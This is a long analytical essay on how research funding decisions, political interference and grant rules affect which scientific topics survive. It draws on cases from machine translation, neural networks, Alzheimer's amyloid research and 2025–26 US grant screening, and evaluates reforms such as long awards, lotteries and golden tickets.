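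CIFAR has an obvious interest in presenting its programme as the origin of modern AI, but the programme was only one of several causes. The results that convinced most researchers after 2010 also needed much faster processors and large collections of labelled images, which no funder could have bought in 1970. Still, when those became available, some people already knew how to use them. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) list automatic translation among deep learning's spectacular successes in *Neurons spike back*. Research on neural networks, which funders had abandoned, therefore eventually solved much of the problem that had defeated an abandoned line of translation research.

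### Alzheimer's disease and amyloid

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta collects in plaques between brain cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up starts the disease. Genetic evidence strongly supports the hypothesis, because rare inherited mutations that increase production of the more harmful forms of amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age. Rival explanations emphasise inflammation, infection, metabolism, or tau, a protein that forms tangles inside brain cells.

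In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the health publication STAT that researchers with alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis had struggled for decades to win grants, publish in leading journals and obtain posts. They blamed the hypothesis's influential supporters. These accounts come from interviews with researchers who were rejected, and some of their proposals may have deserved it. But reviewers, editors and university departments often came from the same small community, so a rejected researcher could not easily find a sympathetic judge elsewhere.

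Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that NIH was spending about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mentioned amyloid, roughly half of its Alzheimer's funding. The share that depended on the amyloid hypothesis was probably lower, because a project can mention amyloid when it uses plaques to confirm a diagnosis or tests a rival theory. The other half included care and prevention as well as rival biological explanations.

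In his article, Piller also questioned images in an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction weakened the case for that form but had little effect on the wider hypothesis, which rests on genetics and other evidence.

Supporters now have a better reply in two drugs that remove amyloid from the brain. The main lecanemab trial, published in 2023, followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months and measured their decline on an 18-point scale. Those on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and those on a placebo by 1.66. Decline was 27% slower on the drug, but the difference was less than half a point. In the donanemab trial of 1,736 people, decline on the same scale was 29% slower, a difference of 0.7 points. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, which has occasionally been fatal.

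These results count against the claim that amyloid is irrelevant, but they are much smaller than one would hope for if amyloid alone drove the disease in people who already have symptoms. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis answer that treatment started too late, after amyloid had set off other damage. Trials in people without symptoms should test this. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it may have received too large a share of the grants.

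The alternatives to targeting amyloid have not yet done better. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, had failed to slow early Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 participants. Researchers had hoped it would work through metabolism and inflammation. One failure does not rule out those explanations, since many amyloid drugs failed before lecanemab showed a benefit.

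Alzheimer's drug development is now fairly diverse. An annual count led by the neurologist Jeffrey Cummings found 138 drugs in 182 trials in 2025, aimed at 15 different disease processes. This suggests that rival approaches survived the alleged crowding-out, although the count includes company trials and does not cover the 1990s and 2000s, when the crowding-out would have done most of its damage.

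### What decided whether a line survived

| Research line | Other sources of support | Cost of continuing | Trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Military and scientific users, foreign governments, companies | High for large systems | A few stayed or moved into companies; American universities stopped training more |
| British AI | Few at home; many laboratories in the United States | High for robots, lower for theory | A group remained at Edinburgh |
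| Neural networks | The US Navy, a private foundation, CIFAR | Low until networks became large | A few stayed; others moved to neighbouring subjects |
| Alzheimer's theories other than amyloid | NIH, charities, companies | Low for early ideas, very high for large trials | Many could work in neighbouring areas of biology |

Having several funders helped most when they wanted different things. The three American agencies behind early machine translation all wanted to read Russian, jointly commissioned one review and largely lost interest together, so they acted almost as a single funder. Canada and the European Commission made different decisions because they had different documents to translate. This is one argument for keeping funders independent, which requires separate judgements as well as separate budgets.

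Research that cost little could continue for longer after public funders withdrew. A theorist with a university salary could keep studying small neural networks with an ordinary grant or none. ALPAC estimated that serious computational work on language needed $600,000–700,000 a year at each centre, which few professors could raise once the agencies had left. In Alzheimer's research, a dissenter may be able to afford the first experiments but not the trial needed to convince others. An unpopular theory can therefore survive for decades without a decisive test.

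Trained people were the hardest thing to replace. Texas still had its old software when Slocum arrived, but he could do little with it and had to start again. The Edinburgh group and CIFAR's members could respond quickly when money or better computers appeared. Keeping a dozen researchers in contact may cost far less than rebuilding a field after they have all retired.

### The lines that nobody remembers

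The histories of machine translation and neural networks are famous partly because both technologies eventually worked, so they are a poor sample of what funders abandon. Suppose agencies drop 100 lines of research, of which only five would have succeeded. If historians write about four of those five and two of the 95 failures, two-thirds of the cases they cover will look like mistakes, even though the agencies were right 95% of the time.

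There is also a bias in the other direction. A promising line may have disappeared before anyone found out that it would have worked. Historians then have no later success to prompt them to re-examine the funding decision, and they would count the line as a failure if they counted it at all. Economists can observe outsiders entering a subfield after an eminent scientist dies, but no similar event shows what an abandoned line of research might have found.

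A fairer study would start with everything a funder supported at the time of a cut and follow all of it, whatever happened later. ALPAC's appendix is a good starting point because it lists the institutions that received National Science Foundation money for machine translation and related work, with the date and size of each grant. A historian could trace the people and ideas from every project on the list and compare them with projects in subjects that the foundation continued to fund. This study would include the projects that deserved to end, though it would still not show what the projects that lost funding would have discovered with more money.

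## How elected governments influence which topics are studied

The agencies that stopped funding machine translation largely made that decision themselves. Elected politicians can also change what researchers study, at any stage of a grant. Before anyone applies, a legislature can give research on one disease more money than research on another, urge an agency to favour a subject, or ban one. While the agency chooses between proposals, political appointees can approve or reject them. Once a grant has begun, a government can demand proof that the work is useful, or cancel it. A government can also signal its priorities simply by renaming an institute, as Britain did in 2025 with its AI Safety Institute.

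### Lobbying and soft earmarks

Congress divides NIH's budget among its institutes. It also often uses soft earmarks, passages in the reports accompanying spending bills that urge NIH to support research on a disease or field. NIH staff told Myers that phone calls and visits often reinforce these requests. The agency has good reason to listen because the people making the requests also decide its budget.

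In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) examined how lobbying by patients' groups affected earmarks and NIH spending for 955 rare diseases, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, between 1998 and 2008. Diseases with more lobbying received more soft earmarks. NIH appeared to respond with targeted calls and similar announcements, but investigator-initiated grants showed no such response. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect at 3–15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

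Lobbying does not necessarily make the choice of topics worse. Hegde and Sampat found more lobbying for diseases that did more harm, and a stronger link between lobbying and funding where the science was more promising. Lobbyists may therefore give Congress useful information. But a scientific advance can attract both lobbyists and money, so lobbying may not explain all of the link.

More money for one disease can also mean less for another. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best found that NIH's spending shifted towards diseases whose advocates could afford to lobby. Diseases that mainly affect women or Black Americans, such as cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia, lost the most. Breast cancer, which has very well organised advocates, was an exception.

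NIH staff can soften a political request by broadening it. During the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus. Myers notes that the resulting call for proposals covered a much wider set of threats, including drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. The staff funded the Zika research Congress wanted and used the same money to fill other gaps.

### Ridicule and the demand for relevance

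Some US senators have publicly criticized government funding of social science. In 1975 Senator William Proxmire gave his first "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful public spending to the National Science Foundation (NSF), for funding a study of why people fall in love. In 2011 Senator Tom Coburn published a report criticizing the NSF.

In 1997 NSF made a project's benefits to society, which it calls "broader impacts", a main criterion for judging proposals. Every applicant now has to explain those benefits. This restricts research much less than a ban does, but it favours projects whose uses are easy to describe in advance.

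### Flagged words and cancelled grants

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against federal programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and against what one order called "gender ideology". Agencies then began screening research grants for words associated with these subjects. The *New York Times* compiled 197 of the flagged terms, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis".

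Much of the keyword list that the National Science Foundation (NSF) used to screen active grants came from Congress. In October 2024, the Republican minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published 696 keywords for identifying diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) grants at NSF. Their list had no force until the new administration took office. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) cites news reports that NSF staff were then screening active grants with a very similar list.

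A flagged word did not automatically end a grant, and a single word is a poor guide to what a project studies. In economics, "equity" may mean shares in a company, "bias" a statistical error and "race" a contest between firms. But the screening had serious consequences. By January 2026, NSF had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. NIH cancelled hundreds more. Johns Hopkins University said its federal research portfolio shrank by $500 million in 2025 through cancellations and fewer new awards.

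Screening may have continued at NIH. *Don't Be Fooled*, a Truthout article hostile to the administration, reports that a group of researchers sued the agency in September 2026. They allege that it uses software to search grants and applications for 235 disfavoured terms and systematically rejects applications containing them.

### Approval by political appointees

A separate order of 7 August 2025, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", gave appointees a regular part in choosing grants. Each agency had to name a senior appointee to review funding announcements and awards (Government Executive, 2025). Trump argued that the existing process favoured applicants with expensive legal help and paid for "unfocused research of marginal social utility". In *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, Yvette Seger (2025), writing for a federation of biological societies,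 called the order an attempt to subvert peer review.

In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, which carries out the president's policies across the agencies, proposed adding this approval to the general rules for federal grants. *Researchers say this new Trump rule could destroy American science* (Nilsen and Freedman, 2026) reports that the proposal would also ban research on DEI and gender and stop federally funded international collaborations. *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that the public sent nearly 500,000 comments by the July deadline.

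Elizabeth Ginexi, the former NIH programme officer, asked whether patients would want oncologists or the White House to decide if a cancer trial was ready. An OMB spokesman replied that grants "were already politicized to promote a far-left agenda" and that the rule would make the process more transparent.

Ginexi's example is about competence, but appointees could also change a field's direction while funding only excellent projects. Suppose 100 scientists apply, reviewers consider 20 of the proposals excellent, and the agency can afford 13. If seven of the excellent proposals are on a subject the government dislikes, an appointee can reject all seven and fund the other 13. The average score of the funded projects need not fall, even though none of them are on that subject. Low success rates make this easier because appointees have more good proposals to choose from.

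### What courts and Congress stopped

Judges have been more willing to protect existing grants than to limit how the government awards new ones. *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a federal judge ruled NIH's grant cancellations "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore some of the money. That August the Supreme Court left in place the judge's ruling against the directives behind the cancellations, but it let the government withhold the money while the case continued because claims for payment probably belonged in a court for contract disputes.

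In July 2026 another federal judge, Indira Talwani, ruled that the government cannot cancel a grant merely because its priorities have changed. The administration had relied on a rule that allows cancellation when an award no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can't revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules* explains that Talwani took this to mean the goals that applied when the agency made the award. The states that brought the case had not challenged past cancellations, so the ruling covered only future ones. Talwani later refused to suspend the ruling.

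Her ruling does not stop a president from setting new research priorities before an agency makes awards, provided that applicants know what they are (Larson, in *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*). A researcher halfway through a study of discrimination would keep the grant under this ruling but might have no chance of renewing it.

Winning a court case may not restore the funding. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a freeze on grants under two Biden-era spending laws but held that it could not force agencies to pay (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about cancelled grants at the University of California (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*).

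Congress has been most effective when it has put its wishes into law. In 2025 NIH tried to cap payments for indirect costs at 15% of a project's direct costs, when some universities charged more than 60%. An appeals court rejected the cap in January 2026, partly because every NIH funding law since 2018 had contained language against such a change (Newsmax's *Trump Cannot Slash NIH Research Funding, Court Rules* (2026)).

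Senators have also used informal pressure. *White House Moves to Take Control of NIH Grants* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the White House drafted an order in September 2026 to create an outside committee that could veto NIH awards that conflicted with the president's agenda. Several senators objected, including the Republican Susan Collins, and the administration withdrew the draft within days. Truthout points out that the administration did not promise to abandon the idea.

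### How economists responded

Researchers may censor themselves, avoiding a subject because they expect trouble, even if they have never received an order or lost a grant. This is hard to measure because there is no public record of the papers they decided not to write.

Rohner and colleagues looked for the influence of elected governments on research topics in 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists usually post working papers before journals review them, so the release date is close to the time of writing. Few of these papers depended directly on the government. Only 17.7% of the American ones acknowledged money from any federal agency.

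The study classed universities as dependent if the federal share of their research spending was above the national median. It counted an American paper as coming from dependent universities if at least half of its authors worked at one. This gave 7,621 such papers and 7,401 others, and the study used 2,943 British papers for comparison.

Rohner and colleagues checked each paper's abstract for flagged words and used a language model to classify whether any appeared in the context of gender, race or the environment. They tested these classifications against the subject codes that economists give their own papers. Of the papers the model linked to gender, 35% carried the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of the rest.

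They then compared the changes before and after January 2025:

effect = change at dependent universities − change at other universities

Suppose the share of papers using flagged words in these contexts falls from 11% to 10% at dependent universities and rises from 11% to 12.5% elsewhere. The effect is the difference between these changes, −2.5 percentage points, even though the share at dependent universities fell by only one point. The real figures followed this general pattern, falling at dependent universities and, if anything, rising at the others.

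| Comparison | Effect (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, dependent and other US universities, averaging yearly estimates | −2.5 | 0.052 |
| Papers, dependent and other US universities, pooling the years | −2.7 | 0.025 |
| Papers, dependent US universities and British ones | −3.0 | 0.068 |
| Same author over time, by the universities of the paper's team | −2.7 | 0.047 |
| Same author over time, by the author's own university | −1.2 | 0.221 |

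The p-value is how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if there were no effect. About 11% of all the papers used flagged words in these contexts, so a fall of 2.5 percentage points is roughly a quarter of the usual share.

The last row shows a weakness in the evidence. It classifies authors by the university where they worked before 2025, which the new policy could not have affected, and shows a smaller fall that could easily be due to chance. Classifying authors by their team gives a clearer result, but authors choose their teams. This is less worrying because Rohner and colleagues found little sign that economists had moved between dependent and other teams after 2024. Some economists at dependent universities probably did change what they wrote, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

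The best evidence for self-censorship is that the results were similar without the papers that acknowledged federal funding. The flagged words applied to federal grants and agencies' own documents, and the government had no direct control over working papers. The decline did not come from universities that had closed diversity offices or removed DEI language from their websites, and it did not deepen after announcements of layoffs and hiring freezes. Administrators may still have discouraged some work privately, which the study could not observe.

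A university's dependence on federal funding seemed to matter more than the amount it received. Universities that received large federal sums but had plenty of other research income were less likely to show the decline than those that relied on the government for most of their budget. Senior economists responded about as much as junior ones, so job security apparently gave little protection.

### Avoiding words or avoiding topics

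Economists who stopped using a flagged word may have kept studying the same topic under a different name. Rohner and colleagues therefore divided the papers by whether gender, race or the environment was their main question or a side issue. Main questions accounted for 1.5 points of the pooled 2.7-point fall and side issues for 1.2, but neither figure was statistically significant on its own.

The change in environmental papers looks more like relabelling. The list contained "climate crisis" but missed many ordinary terms, and before 2025 only a quarter of papers on the environment used a flagged word in that context, so authors could easily avoid the flagged words without changing subject. At dependent universities, use of the flagged environmental words declined relative to other American universities, but the share of papers about the environment hardly changed.

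Research on gender and race is harder to disguise. About 85% of papers on these subjects used a flagged word, since it is difficult to write about women's wages, for example, without the word "women". The estimated fall for these subjects was 1.8 points, but it was too imprecise to show that economists had abandoned them.

The study also covers only 18 months after the policy changed. Work on many papers posted in early 2025 must have begun before the change, so their authors could still reword the abstract but not easily choose a new question. The decline grew from 2025 to 2026, which would fit researchers changing topics more slowly. A PhD student who avoided the subject in 2025 may not post her first paper until 2028 or later.

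Economists get little federal money, so researchers in fields that depend on it more, such as public health, might respond more strongly. But they might also find it harder to change topic, and the study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Accountability and distortion

The main argument for letting politicians influence publicly funded research is that taxpayers pay for it and voters cannot remove a review panel. President Truman vetoed an early bill to create NSF because he thought it left the foundation too far from public control, according to *Rescuing Science* (Turner 2026), a report for the National Association of Scholars. A field's leaders may also agree on a question that matters to few people outside the field, and politicians have more reason than those leaders to notice.

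There is some evidence that the American system already responded to the public. Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Science as a Public Good*, measured how often government documents, news stories and patents cited papers from 294 subfields. They calculated relative use as:

relative use = share of the subfield's papers cited ÷ share of all papers cited

A subfield's relative use in the news is 2 if news stories mention 2% of its papers and 1% of papers overall. Use in government documents alone accounted for 20% of the variation in American funding per paper, use in news alone for 32%, and use in patents alone for 37%. Together, the three accounted for 67%.

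Funding may cause some of this public use, because well-funded laboratories can do more newsworthy research and university press offices can promote it. The data also show little about individual projects. For example, cancer research can receive money in proportion to public interest even if reviewers ignore a good theory of how cancer begins.

Still, Yin and colleagues studied papers from 2005 to 2014, when NIH's panels chose most of its projects and politicians mainly influenced the budget. Their results suggest that a government can match spending to public needs without appointees approving each grant. This gives much more support to the kind of influence Hegde and Sampat described than to the 2025 order.

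Political control is also hard to reconcile with the time research takes. A US presidential term is shorter than a doctorate. If each administration bans what the last one encouraged, a student may graduate in a subject that can no longer get funding. It is therefore sensible for students to choose topics no party cares about, which is a loss to the public even if nobody cancels a grant.

A simple denial is not enough to answer OMB's claim that funding was already political. Rohner and colleagues measured a change after January 2025, so they cannot tell whether economists had previously censored themselves in the other direction. In a 2022 survey they cite, 4% of American academics said that they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their research, talks or other publications. They also cite work suggesting that scientific censorship often comes from other researchers.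 But if colleagues already discourage some questions, a political veto does not protect those questions and adds others for researchers to avoid.

### The case for ending federal academic funding

The National Association of Scholars, a group critical of American universities, wants the federal government to stop funding academic research. J. Scott Turner argues in *Rescuing Science* that this funding has failed and that Congress should gradually reduce it to zero. He thinks discovery needs freedom from a funder's expectations, and that public money always comes with them.

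Turner cites scientists' achievements before the war. Thomas Hunt Morgan did pioneering genetics research in a cramped room with Rockefeller money, and Robert Goddard developed rockets with support from the Smithsonian Institution and the Guggenheim Foundation. By Turner's account, Vannevar Bush hoped to preserve scientists' freedom by giving universities block grants to distribute themselves, but the NSF adopted short project grants modelled on research contracts. Universities came to rely on the income from indirect costs, which gave them a reason to value scientists for the grants they won.

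He agrees with some of the Trump administration's cuts but distrusts its motives. He thinks the administration wants to redirect the existing system towards its own goals, which would leave scientists just as dependent on politics.

Turner's account of the incentives largely fits what soft money and low success rates have done to biomedical research, but his claim that public funding has reduced discovery is much harder to defend. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Li and colleagues, 2018) used quirks in NIH's rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. It found that the extra funding led drug and biotechnology companies to produce more patents. Turner could reply that a patent is not a discovery, but if public money held back research as badly as he believes, companies should have found less to build on where NIH spent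 more.

Turner estimates that government has paid for 60–80% of university research since the war. If that funding ended, private and other sources would have to grow to between two and a half and five times their present size to keep the total the same. Companies would have little reason to fill the gap. Turner might accept a much smaller research system, but he would then need to show that the lost projects were mostly bad ones.

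Nor would private money free scientists from a funder's preferences. The Rockefeller Foundation was already steering researchers with its project grants in the 1930s.

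## Funding rules meant to keep a field broad

Public and private funders both have preferences, so a government that wants a varied field has to limit the influence of any one set of preferences. Reformers have proposed several rules to do this, including longer awards and lotteries, and some agencies have tried them. Most evaluations have measured citations or the winners' backgrounds, and very few have checked whether researchers went on to study a wider range of questions.

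### Long awards to people

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant, and he spent nearly all his effort on the third project. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

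Capecchi would have lost his NIH money if the experiments had failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research organisation, tries to remove that risk by funding people instead of projects. In the 1990s it typically appointed a scientist for five years, let her change topic whenever she liked, and usually renewed the appointment at least once. If it didn't renew, it paid her for two more years while she looked for other money. Myers and Tham note that the institute has since extended the term to seven years.

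*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still had to compete for grants, mostly from NIH. Similar juries had selected both groups, but the Hughes investigators already had more highly cited papers when they were appointed, so a simple comparison would have overstated the programme's effect.

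To correct for this, the study estimated each scientist's chance *p* of a Hughes appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding, career age, sex and type of laboratory. It then gave each prize-winner a weight:

weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A prize-winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts fully, and one with a 10% chance counts about a ninth as much. The study dropped four Hughes investigators too accomplished to match with anyone and 45 prize-winners with almost no chance of appointment. Its preferred estimates compare how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which also removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups.

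Appointment as a Hughes investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before appointment. If the institute had merely picked better scientists, one would expect more successes but not more failures, so appointment seems to have increased risk-taking.

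The evidence on topics is weaker. The subject keywords of Hughes investigators' earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less than those of the prize-winners. The Hughes investigators also worked on slightly newer topics, though this result did not hold in every version of the analysis. A wider range of journals cited their work.

The two groups' output hardly differed for three years after appointment and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder that judged the programme at the end of an ordinary grant might have concluded that it had no effect. The institute's first review was lenient, and a scientist's recent publications predicted only the result of the second, which 28% of those who reached it failed.

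Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the juries were good at spotting people who were about to change direction anyway. Universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists can't apply on their own, but a jury could still choose them. Hughes investigators also got expert feedback and a generous budget along with freedom and security, so the estimates describe the effect of the whole package on a small group of exceptional scientists. Per dollar, the investigators published no more papers than NIH grantees did.

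A public agency would find the package hard to copy on a large scale. Leading scientists would have to spend much more time reviewing each other, and longer commitments would leave the agency more exposed if its budget stopped growing steadily. Congress may also accept a grant for a promising project more readily than a grant for a person. Judging people by their record favours established scientists. NIH launched an award for innovators in 2007 and, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, now aims it at scientists early in their careers.

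### Length and size

Myers and Tham randomised the length of the hypothetical grants they offered to 4,175 American professors, so they could study length separately from a grant's other features. The grants lasted two to ten years and were worth $100,000 to $2 million. Longer grants made almost no difference to whether professors said they would pursue work less related to their current research.

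Real grants vary too little to check this. Among some 222,000 grants to large American research universities between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. Professors did not seem to want such grants much either, since on average they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year of a grant. In 2015, NIH introduced a grant offering more time but less money, partly to encourage new directions. The professors' answers suggest that many researchers would rather have had the money.

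The survey gives slightly more support to small grants. Its estimates imply that a professor offered $100,000 was about four percentage points more likely to choose a new direction than one offered $1 million. After allowing for the number of outcomes tested, this difference could easily be due to chance. The professors were also only saying what they would do, with no obligation to do it.

The usual argument for many small grants is that they let more people choose research questions. Ten grants of $1 million can support ten different ideas, although they may all go to the same one. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research on funding. In Quebec, a minority of researchers held most of the funding, with diminishing returns compared with a more equal division. A large grant may also lead a whole research group to rearrange its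 work around what the funder wants. None of this shows that small grants make a field more varied, and productive researchers may attract larger grants in the first place.

Small grants can waste a lot of time. Thelwall and colleagues cite an estimate that a new proposal to Australia's medical research council took 38 working days to write, and that 79% of proposals failed. At those rates, applicants together spend about 180 working days for each grant awarded. If an agency replaced one large grant with ten small ones and kept the same forms, applicants could spend ten times as long in total. Small grants also can't pay for the large clinical trials needed to test rival theories of Alzheimer's disease.

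Some reformers would abolish most applications and divide the money equally among qualified researchers. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* cites a calculation that equal shares in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States could, on average, maintain current numbers of PhD students and postdocs and leave some money for travel and equipment. The article proposes keeping a separate competition for very expensive projects. Equal shares would protect dissenters who already had university posts, but the people who controlled hiring would then decide who could get the money.

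### Lotteries among fundable proposals

The ranking of good proposals depends partly on who reviews them. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 grant applications, 620 of which were funded. The analysis estimated that 59% of the funded applications would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and that only 9% of all applications would have won every time.

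In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough to fund, and the agency draws the winners at random. Reviewers who are reluctant to fund novel work can still keep a proposal out of the draw, but they can't affect its chances once it is in.

A lottery among proposals that are good enough to fund will, on average, support unconventional work in proportion to its share of those proposals. Suppose 100 proposals are good enough, ten of them reject the field's usual assumptions, and the agency can afford 13. A panel that slightly prefers conventional work might fund none of the ten. A lottery would fund 1.3 of them on average, with a 23% chance of funding none. A lottery won't revive unconventional work if researchers have stopped proposing it altogether.

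The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows first check each application, and about 60% pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports these changes:

| Group | Share of applications before | Share of awards before | Share of applications after | Share of awards after |
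|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Researchers of Black or Black British background | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Most of this change seems to come from a change in who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery. The share of awards going to independent researchers and to those outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%. There was no comparison group, so some of the change might have happened without a lottery.

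Applications to the British Academy rose from about 600 in a round to more than 1,100. In the 2025–26 round it received over 1,200 and made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. The lottery was meant to save reviewers' time, but the extra applications must have used up some of that saving. The academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants accepted the lottery's results more readily.

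The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because three years were too few to judge the research. It has published who won but not whether their topics were more varied. Funders in Austria and Sweden also use lotteries, and a German scheme held its draw before peer review. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study that associated the German draw with more women taking part and a lower estimated cost, but these findings don't show whether the topics were more varied.

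### Awards that one reviewer can secure

A lottery ignores how strongly a reviewer supports a proposal. Averaging hides it. Suppose five reviewers score three proposals from 1 to 10:

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 10, 8, 8, 5, 4 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose reviewers agree that proposal A is good but disagree sharply about proposal B, and the two have the same mean score. If the agency requires a mean of at least 7.5, neither is funded. Under a single-champion rule, often called a golden ticket, each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal. The reviewer who gave B a 10 can use the ticket to fund it, but nobody is likely to use one on A.

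C is the harder case, because a ticket could put it ahead of A despite its lower mean. Suppose C is really worth 10 if its supporter is right and 5 if the others are. If *q* is the chance that the supporter is right, C is worth more than A on average when

10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > 7

or when *q* is above 40%. The case for golden tickets therefore depends on how often a lone enthusiast knows something that the rest of the panel has missed.

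The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. Wang found no study that compared the results of real tickets with those of another rule, so he simulated the choice using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. He identified the papers each rule would have added if the conference had accepted 10% more each year, then compared how often other researchers cited them over the next two years.

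| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest mean score | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 |

The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lone support here means the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the mean. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than papers drawn at random. The highest single score worked fairly well, but apparently because papers with a very high score also tend to have a high mean.

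These results count against the idea that a lone supporter usually has special knowledge, but they don't settle it. A reviewer with only one golden ticket might use it more carefully than she assigns scores. Wang could not trace citations for about 30% of the rejected papers. He also measured average citations, which may hardly reflect the few exceptional successes that supporters of golden tickets hope for.

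The simulation also did not measure variety. The mean-score rule and the disagreement rule had only 67 of 686 chosen papers in common, so changing the rule can change which papers are chosen, but whether it would bring in more topics is unknown. At ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, programme directors choose the proposals themselves. Wang cites a study which found that they favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, with no significant loss of short-term performance.

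A golden ticket also gives a biased reviewer the power to fund a friend. NIH's panels already favour applicants whose work their members know, and a ticket would let a reviewer override any colleagues who objected. An agency would at least need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

In the same simulation, drawing at random from the rejected papers did 6.6 percentile points worse than taking those with the next-highest means. This is a rough estimate of how much worse lotteries do than ranking, and the gap should be smaller in a scheme like the British Academy's, where weak proposals never reach the draw.

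### Block funding and separate agencies

These rules all change how an agency chooses research, but a government can also leave the choice to universities and institutes by giving each a lump sum, known as block funding. A researcher whose ideas do badly with a national panel may then need to persuade only her own department. Neural network research survived years of scarce funding partly because a few researchers had university salaries and could continue at little cost.

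There is almost no evidence on whether block funding makes research more varied. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study in which block-funded National Science Foundation centres did not seem to increase their members' journal output but did improve their links with companies. Neither result shows whether the centres' members studied a wider range of topics. A department head can be as orthodox as a review panel, and a junior researcher may find it harder to escape a department head than to apply to another funder. Block funding is most likely to keep a field broad if the institutions have different leaders with different views, and if researchers can move between them.

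A government can get some of the same benefit by dividing its money among several agencies. If each of *n* agencies has an independent chance *a* of accepting a proposal, then

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

An unconventional proposal with a 20% chance at each of three agencies has a 49% chance of being funded by at least one, if the agencies decide independently. If they use the same reviewers and always agree, the chance stays at 20%. The three agencies that funded early American machine translation came close to this second case. Separate agencies also require scientists to write more applications, and they give bad proposals more chances. A proposal with a 5% chance at each agency has a 14% chance overall.

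Some evidence links a research group's funding to the source of its ideas. Thelwall and colleagues cite research on German science and engineering groups in 2000. Groups that got a large share of their money from big companies tended to get ideas from business, while those that relied mainly on public money got them from within science. But groups with commercial interests may have sought commercial money, so this correlation doesn't show that funding shaped their ideas.

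The Howard Hughes study is a better example. Hughes investigators could still apply to NIH, but its panels gave them worse scores than the prize-winners, even though the investigators were producing more of the most cited papers. They may have put less effort into applications they didn't need to win, or their work may have become more adventurous and NIH's reviewers disliked it. With only one funder, those scientists would have had more reason to play safe.

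### Which rules have causal evidence

Only the Howard Hughes study offers reasonably good causal evidence that a real funding rule changed what scientists studied. The change in topics was modest, and the jury's skill at choosing people might explain some of it. The study also shows only that individual scientists changed direction, which does not necessarily make a whole field more varied, since they could all move to the same new subject.

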